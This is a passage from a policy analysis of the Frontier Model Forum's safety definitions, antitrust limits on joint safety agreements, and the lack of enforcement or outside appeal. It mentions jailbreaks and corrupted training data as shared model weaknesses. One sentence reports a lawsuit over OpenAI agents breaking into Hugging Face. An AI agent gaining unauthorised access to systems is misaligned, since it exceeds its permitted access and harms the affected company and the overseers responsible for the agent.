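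| A rival copies a closed model without permission and adds equally strong safeguards | Lower | High | Probably adversarial |
| Someone copies an open model under a permissive licence and adds no safeguards | High | Low | Authorised |
| A developer makes a smaller version of its own model and keeps the safeguards | Lower | None | Authorised |

In the second and third cases, the labels depend on permission rather than danger. This is debatable in the second case, because the Forum writes mostly about "malicious actors" and says only that adversarial distillation "often" breaks a developer's terms. It is clearer in the third, because the Forum explicitly treats distillation under a permissive open-source licence as authorised. A definition based only on safety would depend instead on whether the copy keeps adequate safeguards.

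This is one of the better signs that members' commercial interests have shaped a definition, but it isn't conclusive. The Forum might have based the definition on permission simply because that is easier to apply. Anyone can check whether a licence allows copying, but a developer may never learn what safeguards someone else's copy has.

Other supporters of action against distillation also describe it partly as a property issue. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to share information about Chinese distillation through the Forum. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, described this as an effort to stop the theft of the companies' "proprietary information".

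But people with no model to protect also make the security argument. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that industry's defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should respond. It warns that Chinese companies are trying to copy American models, including some that could have military uses. The Forum would therefore have had a good reason to choose this topic even if its members had nothing to lose.

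Evidence of capture in the Forum's choice of topics would have to come from what it leaves out. None of the titles of its 18 briefs concerns persuasion, protection for whistleblowers or the conditions for halting development, any of which could hurt members' interests. But the Forum has published a full technical report on third-party assessments, which can expose a member's mistakes. With so few publications, the pattern could reflect limited staff as easily as self-interest.

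### Who holds the facts

IAPS's evidence includes findings by Anthropic and OpenAI that the Chinese company DeepSeek had attacked their models in this way. Those firms can see how customers use their models, which outsiders mostly can't. An independent institute can reach its own conclusions about such findings, but it depends on the companies to disclose them.

The Forum has sometimes reduced this dependence. It printed its members' biological thresholds side by side, which let readers see that the "slight variations" between them were fairly large. The research fund it now manages paid for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which regulators and academics can use to test members' models for themselves.

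Another project is harder to judge. The fund paid Nemesys Insights to develop about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models can help someone make a bacterial weapon. In December 2025, the Forum reported that publication was waiting for a review of whether the material could be dangerous. Such a review is sensible, and there is no sign that members wanted to hide the results. But outsiders can't tell whether safety is the real reason for the delay unless someone independent has seen the material.

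### How the Forum compares with a standards body

In Circular A-119, the White House's budget office strongly prefers that federal agencies use private "voluntary consensus standards" rather than standards they write themselves (OMB, 2016). The policy is still in use, and the Department of Energy's *OMB A119 Federal Participation Activities* (2026) has templates for the department's annual reports under it.

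A body that produces such standards must have certain attributes, which a related statute quoted by Contreras (2019) lists as openness, balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. Due process, the most detailed of these, includes notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other participants' objections and an impartial way to resolve disagreements, according to *Alternatives to LEED*, a Walls & Ceilings article on building standards.

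| Attribute | Meaning | The Forum's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part | Outsiders can advise and sometimes comment, but only developers or deployers of frontier models can join |
| Balance | No single interest dominates | AI developers hold all six seats on the board |
| Due process | Participants can study drafts, see objections and get an impartial response | It held a comment period for the jailbreak scale but hasn't described an impartial way to resolve objections |
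| Appeals | Someone impartial hears complaints about the process | It describes no appeals process |
| Consensus | Participants reach general agreement after considering objections fairly | It reports agreement mainly among its members |

The Forum falls furthest short on balance among interests, and better procedures wouldn't fix that while only AI developers can vote. It could improve its due process much more easily. OMB received more than 80 comments on its proposal to revise the Circular, and published them along with its responses to the main points. The Forum could do the same with the comments on its jailbreak scale with little effort.

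Like the Forum, many industry consortia have procedures that don't fully meet these criteria. Contreras reports that in June 2019 the Justice Department raised a similar doubt about AMTSO, an association concerned with testing anti-malware software, arguing that it was still an open question whether AMTSO had the attributes of a standards body. Symantec, which sold anti-malware software, was one of AMTSO's principal members.

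A federal agency could still use a Forum document. OMB lets agencies use other private standards where no suitable consensus standard exists or where a consensus standard would work less well, and it says this flexibility is useful for emerging technologies. Agencies should consider how far a standard meets the consensus criteria, along with its effectiveness and availability. The Forum's lack of balance would therefore count against its documents without ruling them out.

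### The Forum's replies

One of the Forum's answers to the charge that it serves its members is its policy against lobbying. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate "specific policy measures". This is a real restraint, since American business leagues are generally free to lobby.

Meserole's testimony also shows how much influence the ban on lobbying still allows. He told lawmakers that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective without parallel action on distillation. He also advised them to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, one of which the Forum runs, rather than create entirely new ones. The advice may well be right, and giving it need not count as lobbying, but it was policy advice that favoured his organisation. The ban also does little to stop firms from capturing the meanings of safety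 terms, because a firm that can interpret its own promise leniently has less need to ask for a lenient law.

The Forum also consults outside experts, who can correct technical errors and warn of dangers that the firms have missed. Their help has probably improved the biology briefs. But they have no seat on the board, and the Forum doesn't report what it did with their objections, so consulting them doesn't give outsiders more control over its decisions.

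The Frontier Model Forum's candour is a stronger answer to the concern about capture. In its June 2025 report on mitigations, the Forum set out to document the "known limitations" of its members' approaches. Much of the evidence against its definitions comes from its own publications, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive. But a candid Forum can still be lenient, and a firm can still exploit an ambiguity after the Forum has pointed it out.

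Finally, the Forum can reply that it only supports the development of standards and doesn't claim to set them, so it may be unfair to hold it to the criteria for a standards body. Meserole weakened this reply when he told the subcommittee that the Forum had "pioneered" standards as well as practices. Even without that remark, the reply implies that the Forum's documents only describe what six firms do and recommend, which would give them no special authority over what those firms' promises to the public mean.

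## Antitrust limits on agreeing what safety terms mean

The Forum may have a legal reason to describe and recommend rather than rule on what a promise means. Its six members are competitors, and American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. If antitrust concerns are why "significant" uplift has no numerical threshold, the vague wording is weaker evidence of capture.

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A plaintiff must prove that firms made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. A developer that independently delays a model has made no agreement, so the delay doesn't violate section 1, however long it lasts.

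*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts have two main ways of judging whether an agreement unreasonably restrains trade. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal "per se", without considering the firms' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win can normally recover three times their proven losses.

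### From a shared glossary to a joint delay

The table applies these rules to Northgate and Eastbrook, the two invented developers. No court has decided a case quite like any of these, so the last column is a prediction.

| Case | What the firms agree | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | "Uplift" means the extra help a model gives a person | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| Shared numerical threshold | A gain of 15 percentage points is "significant", but each firm decides what to do about it | Probably rule of reason, with more risk |
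| Joint promise to delay | Neither firm will release a model past that threshold for six months | A court could condemn it outright as a limit on output |
| Exclusion of a rival | A third firm's safeguards are inadequate, and customers should avoid its model | Rule of reason if a fair standards process led to the finding; possibly condemned outright if the firms simply organised a boycott |

Defining a term together carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to act on it, because each firm can still sell what it likes. A shared definition can even help competition, since customers can compare two firms' claims more easily if both use "uplift" the same way. But if the firms promise each other to hold back their models, customers lose products they would have had under competition.

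In AI safety, though, a definition can come close to an agreement to act. Northgate and Eastbrook have each publicly promised to hold back any model that gives "significant" uplift and lacks sufficient safeguards. Once they agree that "significant" means 15 points, they have also partly agreed on when both will hold back. A lawyer could reasonably worry about that number even if neither firm promised the other anything about releases.

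The same issue arises in proposals for a coordinated pause. Felstead ranks the antitrust risk of four versions of a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. The risk is small if each firm decides for itself under public pressure, but considerable if the firms sign a pausing agreement. It is probably lower than that if each firm contracts separately with the same auditor, although one firm's failed test would still stop another firm's work. If a law requires the pause, the firms don't violate antitrust law by obeying it. The Forum's members are closest to the first version, because each publishes its own safety framework and applies it alone.

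An agreement between competitors may violate antitrust law even if they have a good safety reason for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a Supreme Court case about engineers whose professional society banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable about catastrophic risks from AI, but that a company's lawyers could not count on it. He also points out that the commitments, notification and verification that make a pause effective also help a plaintiff prove that the firms had an agreement.

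### An unofficial reading of the boiler code

The closest precedent for the Forum's role as an interpreter is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, a 1982 Supreme Court case. The Society is a non-profit that writes engineering codes, and most American states had adopted its boiler code. The code required boilers to have a device that automatically cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a smaller rival, sold one with a time delay, and in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

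John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the Society's subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking the Society whether a device with a time delay complied. The Society's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, as was routine. Hardin drafted the answer himself. He did not have to refer it to the full subcommittee because the Society treated it as an unofficial communication.

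The answer, which a Society official signed, suggested that a time delay made the device unsafe. The code did not prohibit time delays, and a manufacturer could allow for one by making the device respond at a higher water level. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople still used the answer to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the Society's answer from a former customer and asked for a correction. In 1972 the Society replied that the code was not intended to forbid time delays, but it also confirmed its first answer and repeated the warning about water levels. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, helped draft this reply too. Hydrolevel still met resistance from customers and eventually went out of business.

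Hydrolevel sued the three organisations. McDonnell & Miller and the insurer settled, while the Society fought the case and lost. The Society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable because Hardin and James had acted with "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders reasonably believed they spoke for the Society. Customers trusted the answer because it came from the Society. The Court also reasoned that a body with so much power over other firms' businesses would take more care to prevent abuse of that power if it had to pay for the harm.

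The case shows that an association can't escape liability just by calling an interpretation unofficial. It does not show that an honest interpretation is unlawful, since the people who wrote this one were trying to hurt a competitor. The boiler code also had far more legal force than anything the Forum has published.

The risk would be greatest if the Forum applied its terms to particular products. If an employee of a member firm used the jailbreak scale to give a non-member's model an unfairly severe rating in the Forum's name, and the member's salespeople showed the rating to customers, the case would resemble *Hydrolevel* quite closely. The Forum therefore has a sound legal reason to be careful about ruling on whether a particular firm's safeguards are adequate, but a much weaker one for leaving a general term undefined.

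### Protection for standards bodies

Six years later, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a more open form of manipulation. The National Fire Protection Association published a model electrical code that many state and local governments adopted. A proposed change to the code would have allowed plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, as well as steel. Steel producers recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and paid their expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued.

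Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, argued that it was only trying to influence governments, which antitrust law generally permits. The Court rejected this defence because the producers had used voting power in a private association whose members had a financial interest in the result. It accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement and fair procedures stop biased members from controlling them. It also observed that agreeing on a product standard implicitly means agreeing not to make or buy some products.

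Steel producers had to pack a meeting to control the vote, whereas AI developers already hold all six seats on the Forum's board. The Forum would therefore struggle to point to procedures that keep interested firms from controlling the result. This does not make its definitions unlawful, but it would have to rely more on the quality of its technical reasons and on each firm's freedom to ignore the definition.

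American law gives some standards bodies limited protection. According to Felstead, courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the government can limit any damages to the actual loss, so in the earlier example it would pay $10 million instead of $30 million. It may also recover its legal fees if it wins. The protection covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one, which would suit the Forum.

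The Forum probably does not qualify for the statute's protection, because the statute requires the attributes of a standards body, including a balance of interests that the Forum lacks. Even if it did qualify, the statute would protect the organisation but not its member firms, which could still face claims for triple damages.

Member firms could instead register a joint research venture under the same law. Felstead thinks the law would probably cover joint work on testing methods and the exchange of technical benchmarks. But the firms would need a contract, and the law does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products. The firms could probably use such a venture to develop a test for uplift, but not to agree to withhold models that fail the test.

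The main European rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, prohibits agreements between firms and decisions by their associations that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A non-binding recommendation can count as such a decision if it coordinates members' conduct. Firms can defend a restriction if it produces benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standards agreement normally raises no concern if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. The Forum's documents are voluntary and public, but only its members control their content, so the Forum could not rely fully on those guidelines.

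### What the members tell one another

Competitors can also get into trouble by exchanging information, especially about future prices or products, because it can help them coordinate without a formal agreement. In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025, the Forum described a voluntary arrangement with a narrow scope. Member firms can share three kinds of information:

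- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to models
- "capabilities of concern", such as skills that could help with weapons or cyberattacks

The Forum spent about a year defining the scope and the legal protections with member firms' experts and lawyers. Firms can discuss jailbreaks fairly safely because discussing one reveals little about prices or release dates. Capabilities of concern are more sensitive, because if Northgate warns Eastbrook that its own unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws, it also reveals something about its next product.

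The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, through a system that ensured "antitrust compliance". It didn't report how often they shared information or what the legal rules were. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had already found that the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers.

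The progress report also shows that members have worked out some meanings in private. The Forum used the agreement to develop test data and documents on emerging practice for how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. It said in February that it hoped to share more about them later in the year. The documents could make members' safeguards more consistent, but outsiders can't use them until the Forum publishes them. They also suggest that antitrust concerns have not stopped members from developing fairly detailed guidance together.

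The Forum returned to the subject in May 2026 with an issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. NIST (2026) published slides of the same title from a workshop that month. The slides define information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. The distinction is useful for antitrust because a firm that reports an incident to the government by itself has made no agreement with a competitor. The Forum's own arrangement is a narrow form of information sharing by the slides' definition, since it began with developers alone.

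Members' handling of distillation shows how far they think antitrust law lets them go. Despite the April 2026 plan to share information about distillation through the Forum, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, according to Meserole's testimony, quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). They had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns.

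Antitrust risk depends largely on whether firms are defining a term or acting on it together. When firms describe the signs of a distillation attack to one another, each still decides for itself whom to serve. But they could face a claim of organising a boycott if they agree to refuse the same customer, or of restricting output if they all delay wider access to new models to prevent copying.

### The lawsuit and the waiver

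On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely largely on events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the United States.

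The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, so the case depends heavily on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have rejected the view that competitors break section 1 merely by adapting to one another's behaviour. The companies could argue that they only expressed similar opinions. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claim.

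The Forum is not a defendant, but the case is relevant to how it writes. When it reports an "emerging consensus" among its members, it may give them a focal point, but it also gives a plaintiff a statement to quote as evidence of an agreement. Reporting a consensus about what a word means would be safer for the Forum than reporting one about when members will release their models.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Both may be right, since some joint safety work is already fairly safe legally, while a joint slowdown is not. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer, argues that firms have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

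Congress was already considering a broader exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had introduced in July. The bill would allow firms to share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay models. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their action had another purpose. They would also have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the scope of the restriction before a joint delay. The bill would keep these notices secret, so the public might never learn what limit the firms had agreed on.

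The bill is also vague in some of the same ways as the safety frameworks. For example, it covers the risk that AI could "substantially facilitate" the development of a biological weapon, but it does not define "substantially". If firms relied on this provision to justify a delay, a court would have to decide how much help is substantial, and the firms could cite the Forum's documents as evidence.

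The bill's supporters object that agency guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or state authorities from suing. The Just Security article makes this argument and notes that Congress passed a similar exemption for sharing cybersecurity information in 2015, about 20 months after federal agencies issued guidance. People who helped shape the bill wrote the article, so it is not a neutral source. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

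Many others distrust the request for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the companies' sincerity in seeking both regulation and exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse".

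In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. The Chamber represents businesses and didn't report how many experts replied, so these informed opinions can't be treated as a survey of the profession.

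The agencies have asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre, wants the guidelines to give more certainty about standards and safety testing. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, asks for favourable treatment of safety standards that remain "open and nondiscriminatory". The Forum would clearly benefit from that proposal only if it let more people take part.

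### Whether antitrust explains the vague wording

There is some evidence that antitrust law limits agreement on what safety terms mean. Meserole's testimony shows that legal caution has limited what Forum members discuss. The antitrust agencies added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing the guidelines for collaboration that they had issued in 2000. But the Forum's brief on components, published a month before the withdrawal, was already vague about when firms must stop. The old guidelines would probably have given members little reassurance anyway. One of their "safety zones" applied only to collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less, and Felstead doubts that such limits would help frontier developers.

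Antitrust is a poor explanation for the Forum's stopping rule. The rule's wording on deployment covers only release to the public, dropping the Seoul text's coverage of internal use. A lawyer worried about section 1 should find an agreement to withhold products from customers more alarming than an agreement not to use an unsafe model internally.

Members have also worked together on a numerical scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale carries less antitrust risk than a numerical threshold because a firm can rate a jailbreak without promising to withdraw the model. Still, it shows that antitrust law does not prevent competitors from defining "severe" more precisely.

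The two explanations lead to different predictions, which the table compares.

| Evidence | If lawyers are the obstacle | If firms don't want to be bound |
|---|---|---|
| What each firm publishes alone | Exact limits, since a firm can set its own | Vague limits there too |
| Requests to the government | A request for advice on a particular definition | No request, or a request only for a general exemption |
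| Early drafts | Lawyers removed a number because of antitrust risk | A member removed it because its model might exceed it |
| Wording after an exemption or clear guidance | More exact | Still vague |

Only the first row has much public evidence, and that evidence favours the second explanation. Section 1 does not stop Anthropic or Google from deciding alone what "significant" means and publishing the answer. Yet Stelling and colleagues' scores showed that developers have done little to set measurable limits for their own safeguards. Honest scientific doubts about choosing a number might explain why a firm hasn't published one, but antitrust law does not.

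Firms may have a different legal worry, which is being sued under California's law. A firm is easier to sue if its framework promises action at 15 points than if it promises action on "significant" uplift. A lawyer who advises against the number for that reason is being cautious, but the purpose is to keep the firm from being bound.

The Forum could test the antitrust explanation without waiting for Congress. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter explaining how it might respond to a proposed arrangement. Just Security's article objects that this often takes months, which is a serious problem when firms need to respond to an attack. The delay matters much less for a definition that the Forum has left open since May 2025. The Forum could submit a proposed number for "significant" uplift and state that each member remains free to decide what to release. If the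 department had no objection and the members still refused to adopt any number, antitrust would no longer be a convincing excuse.

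## No enforcement and no outside appeal

Even if the Forum's members agreed on a number for "significant" uplift, somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model had reached it, and somebody would have to act if the developer ignored the answer. These are separate powers, and one body need not hold them all:

- to say what a term means (a gain of 15 percentage points is "significant")
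- to decide whether a firm complied (Northgate's model produced a gain of 18 points, and Northgate released it without the safeguards it had promised)
- to impose a consequence (Northgate must withdraw the model or pay a fine)

The Forum's power to interpret safety terms is weak because it can publish a definition but can't make members use it. It has no known power to judge or punish a member's conduct.

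The Frontier Model Forum's page on its mission and governance describes its executive director, operating board and fees, but no way to complain about a member and no procedure for ruling on a complaint. An early version of its membership page listed what a firm had to show to join, but didn't mention suspension, expulsion or any other consequence for a member that later stopped meeting those criteria. The Forum's bylaws may well let the board remove a member, as many associations' bylaws do, but an outsider would have no obvious way to start the process.

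The information-sharing agreement is the closest thing the members have to a binding arrangement with one another. Its full text isn't public, so a commenter in an online discussion titled *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell how the firms would enforce it, "if at all".

### A dispute about a crossed threshold

Suppose Northgate joins the Forum and releases a model after concluding that it doesn't significantly help novices create biological threats. An outside researcher gives novices a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. With the internet alone, 10% succeed, and with Northgate's model, 25% do. The researcher says the model has crossed the non-expert threshold. Northgate replies that 21% of novices succeed with other models already on the market, so its own adds only four points. It also says a stand-in task proves little about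 what novices could do in a real laboratory.

Both sides can cite the Forum because it has left two questions open. Its core threshold compares a model with "other available resources", but the Forum has not settled whether those include other AI models. It also has not settled how far a firm may discount results from simplified tasks. The table lists where the researcher could go next.

| Place | What it could decide | What it could do |
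|---|---|---|
| Northgate's managers | Whether to accept the finding | Add safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Northgate's board | Whether managers followed the safety framework | Overrule them |
| An auditor that Northgate hires | Whether Northgate kept its promises, if its contract covers that | Report to Northgate |
| The Forum | Whether to clarify its own definition | Publish a new brief |
| The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | What the model can do, if the center tests it | Tell other officials |
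| The US Commerce Department | Whether export controls should apply | Restrict access to the model |
| The Federal Trade Commission | Whether Northgate deceived its customers | Seek an order against it |
| California's Attorney General | Whether Northgate broke its own framework or misled the public about it | Seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Whether the report describes a "critical safety incident" | Record it and alert others |
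| The EU's AI Office | Whether Northgate broke the AI Act | Demand information, test the model, or seek a fine or restrictions |
| A court | Whether Northgate violated a claimant's legal rights | Award damages or order a change |
| Journalists and other researchers | Whether the evidence convinces them | Damage Northgate's reputation |

California's Attorney General looks like the best prospect for an outside appeal, because state law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But only the Attorney General can bring a case, and the office doesn't have to answer the researcher's letter. Northgate could also use the law's good-faith defence. The Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the law defines these by events such as injury or loss of control over a model, so a worrying test result probably doesn't qualify.

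In Europe, companies that build products on Northgate's model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. A researcher has no such right and would have to persuade officials or the independent scientific panel that advises them. In an ordinary court, the person suing would have to show how Northgate had harmed them. Duball reported a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the software company Hugging Face, but the plaintiffs in that case rely on a computer-crime law, and the researcher in this dispute has no break-in to cite.

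The White House accord of September 2026 adds an outside auditor for each of the six companies that signed it. In December the companies agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

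An auditor could look at evidence that Northgate would never show the researcher. But Northgate would choose and pay the auditor, and the companies have not said whether outsiders can bring complaints to an auditor. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the internal standards are due, so they may have to choose their own standards for judging a company.

The researcher can always publish, but under the Forum's reporting tiers the detailed methods would stay private, so the public would have no way to judge whether the researcher's number or the developer's was right.

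Governments may create better routes. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, and had commissioned a report that covers biosecurity and accountability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under one, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies, and models would have to meet official safety standards. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until such a law passes, Northgate can reject the researcher's finding and keep selling the model unless an official decides to step in.

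### Anthropic withdraws a promise to pause

Anthropic had committed to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It tested the Forum's role in February 2026 when it withdrew that commitment, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones could set the pace.

The Forum does not appear to have responded in public. In the same month it published its report on cyber risks, a brief on distillation and an update on information sharing. By September it had published no new general account of what a safety framework should contain. Anthropic has remained a member.

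The Forum hardly needed to change a definition, because its existing stopping rule was loose enough. The rule called for "appropriate action" and gave restrictions only as examples, so a firm that publishes a risk report, explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and then carries on can argue that it has taken appropriate action too. Because the wording fits both Anthropic's promise and its withdrawal, nobody could use it to show that Anthropic had given up something the Forum requires. The early membership criteria would not have helped either, since they required only review processes that "may lead to" a delay.

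A body with the power to judge compliance might also have found nothing wrong. A firm that changes its promise before it takes effect has arguably not broken it, and the Seoul signatories had reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change. California's law similarly requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An adjudicator would need some control over amendments to protect the public from withdrawn promises, such as the power to impose a waiting period or to hold a firm to its old policy for any model already in training.

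Other people did object. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a November statement that accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy and GovAI analysed the change. In the same week as the statement, Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors had many reasons to buy, but the withdrawn promise evidently did not put off enough of them to spoil the sale.

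### How credit traders settle an unclear term

Private firms can build a system that interprets terms and produces binding answers. Traders in credit default swaps have had one since 2009. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular premium, and the other pays out if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a failure to pay. It can be unclear whether a credit event has happened, and a lot of money may depend on the answer.

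Regional bodies called Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees make that decision for the whole market. On 1 March 2012, for example, the European committee decided unanimously that Greece's debt restructuring had not yet led to a credit event. On 9 March, after Greece had used legal clauses to force reluctant bondholders into the deal, the committee decided unanimously that a credit event had occurred.

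Each committee is designed to have 15 voting members: ten dealers, which are mostly large banks, and five other market participants, such as investment funds. To decide that a credit event has occurred, at least 80% must agree, or 12 of the 15. The dealers can't reach 12 by themselves. If neither side gets 80%, the question goes to three outside reviewers, who hear arguments for both answers. Their power depends on how divided the committee was:

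- After a vote of 11 to 4, all three reviewers must agree before they can overturn the majority's answer.
- After a vote of 8 to 7, any two of the three can decide.

The five non-dealers can therefore force an outside review by voting together, even if every dealer opposes them. The committees also publish how each member voted. The Forum does not publish its votes or send its disagreements to anyone outside.

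The committees' rulings are binding because traders agree in advance to accept them, under standard contract terms from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body. A committee interprets the term "credit event" and applies it to the facts. If it finds that a credit event occurred and a seller refuses to pay, the buyer can sue for the money in an ordinary court.

Critics of the committees complain that members often hold the swaps they are ruling on. The system tolerates this partly because every swap has a buyer who gains from a credit event and a seller who loses, so the members' interests often conflict. Six AI developers ruling on the meaning of "significant" would mostly gain from the same lenient answer. A similar committee for AI would need members who could lose from leniency, such as insurers, business customers or biosecurity specialists. It would also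 need access to private test results, whereas credit committees rely largely on public information.

A developer could copy the contractual part without waiting for the rest of the industry. Northgate could commit in its safety framework to follow a named outside panel's decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Refusing to follow that decision could then break California's law. No court has tested this idea, and Northgate could still amend the framework, but the commitment would give our researcher an outside body to appeal to.

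### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might hold more of these powers than the Forum does. The plan grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that developers would fund an American standards body that would vet models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

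Hassabis took FINRA, the American self-regulator for brokerage firms, as his model. FINRA writes rules, decides whether a firm has broken them, and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so expulsion can end a business. A firm that loses its case can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and then to a federal court. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains that FINRA gets its authority from the SEC.

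The Trump administration considered something similar. Claims Journal reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The fullest account of how federal oversight failed is a Chinese-language article, 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

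OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify auditors. It would also clarify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made, a task that bears directly on the Forum.

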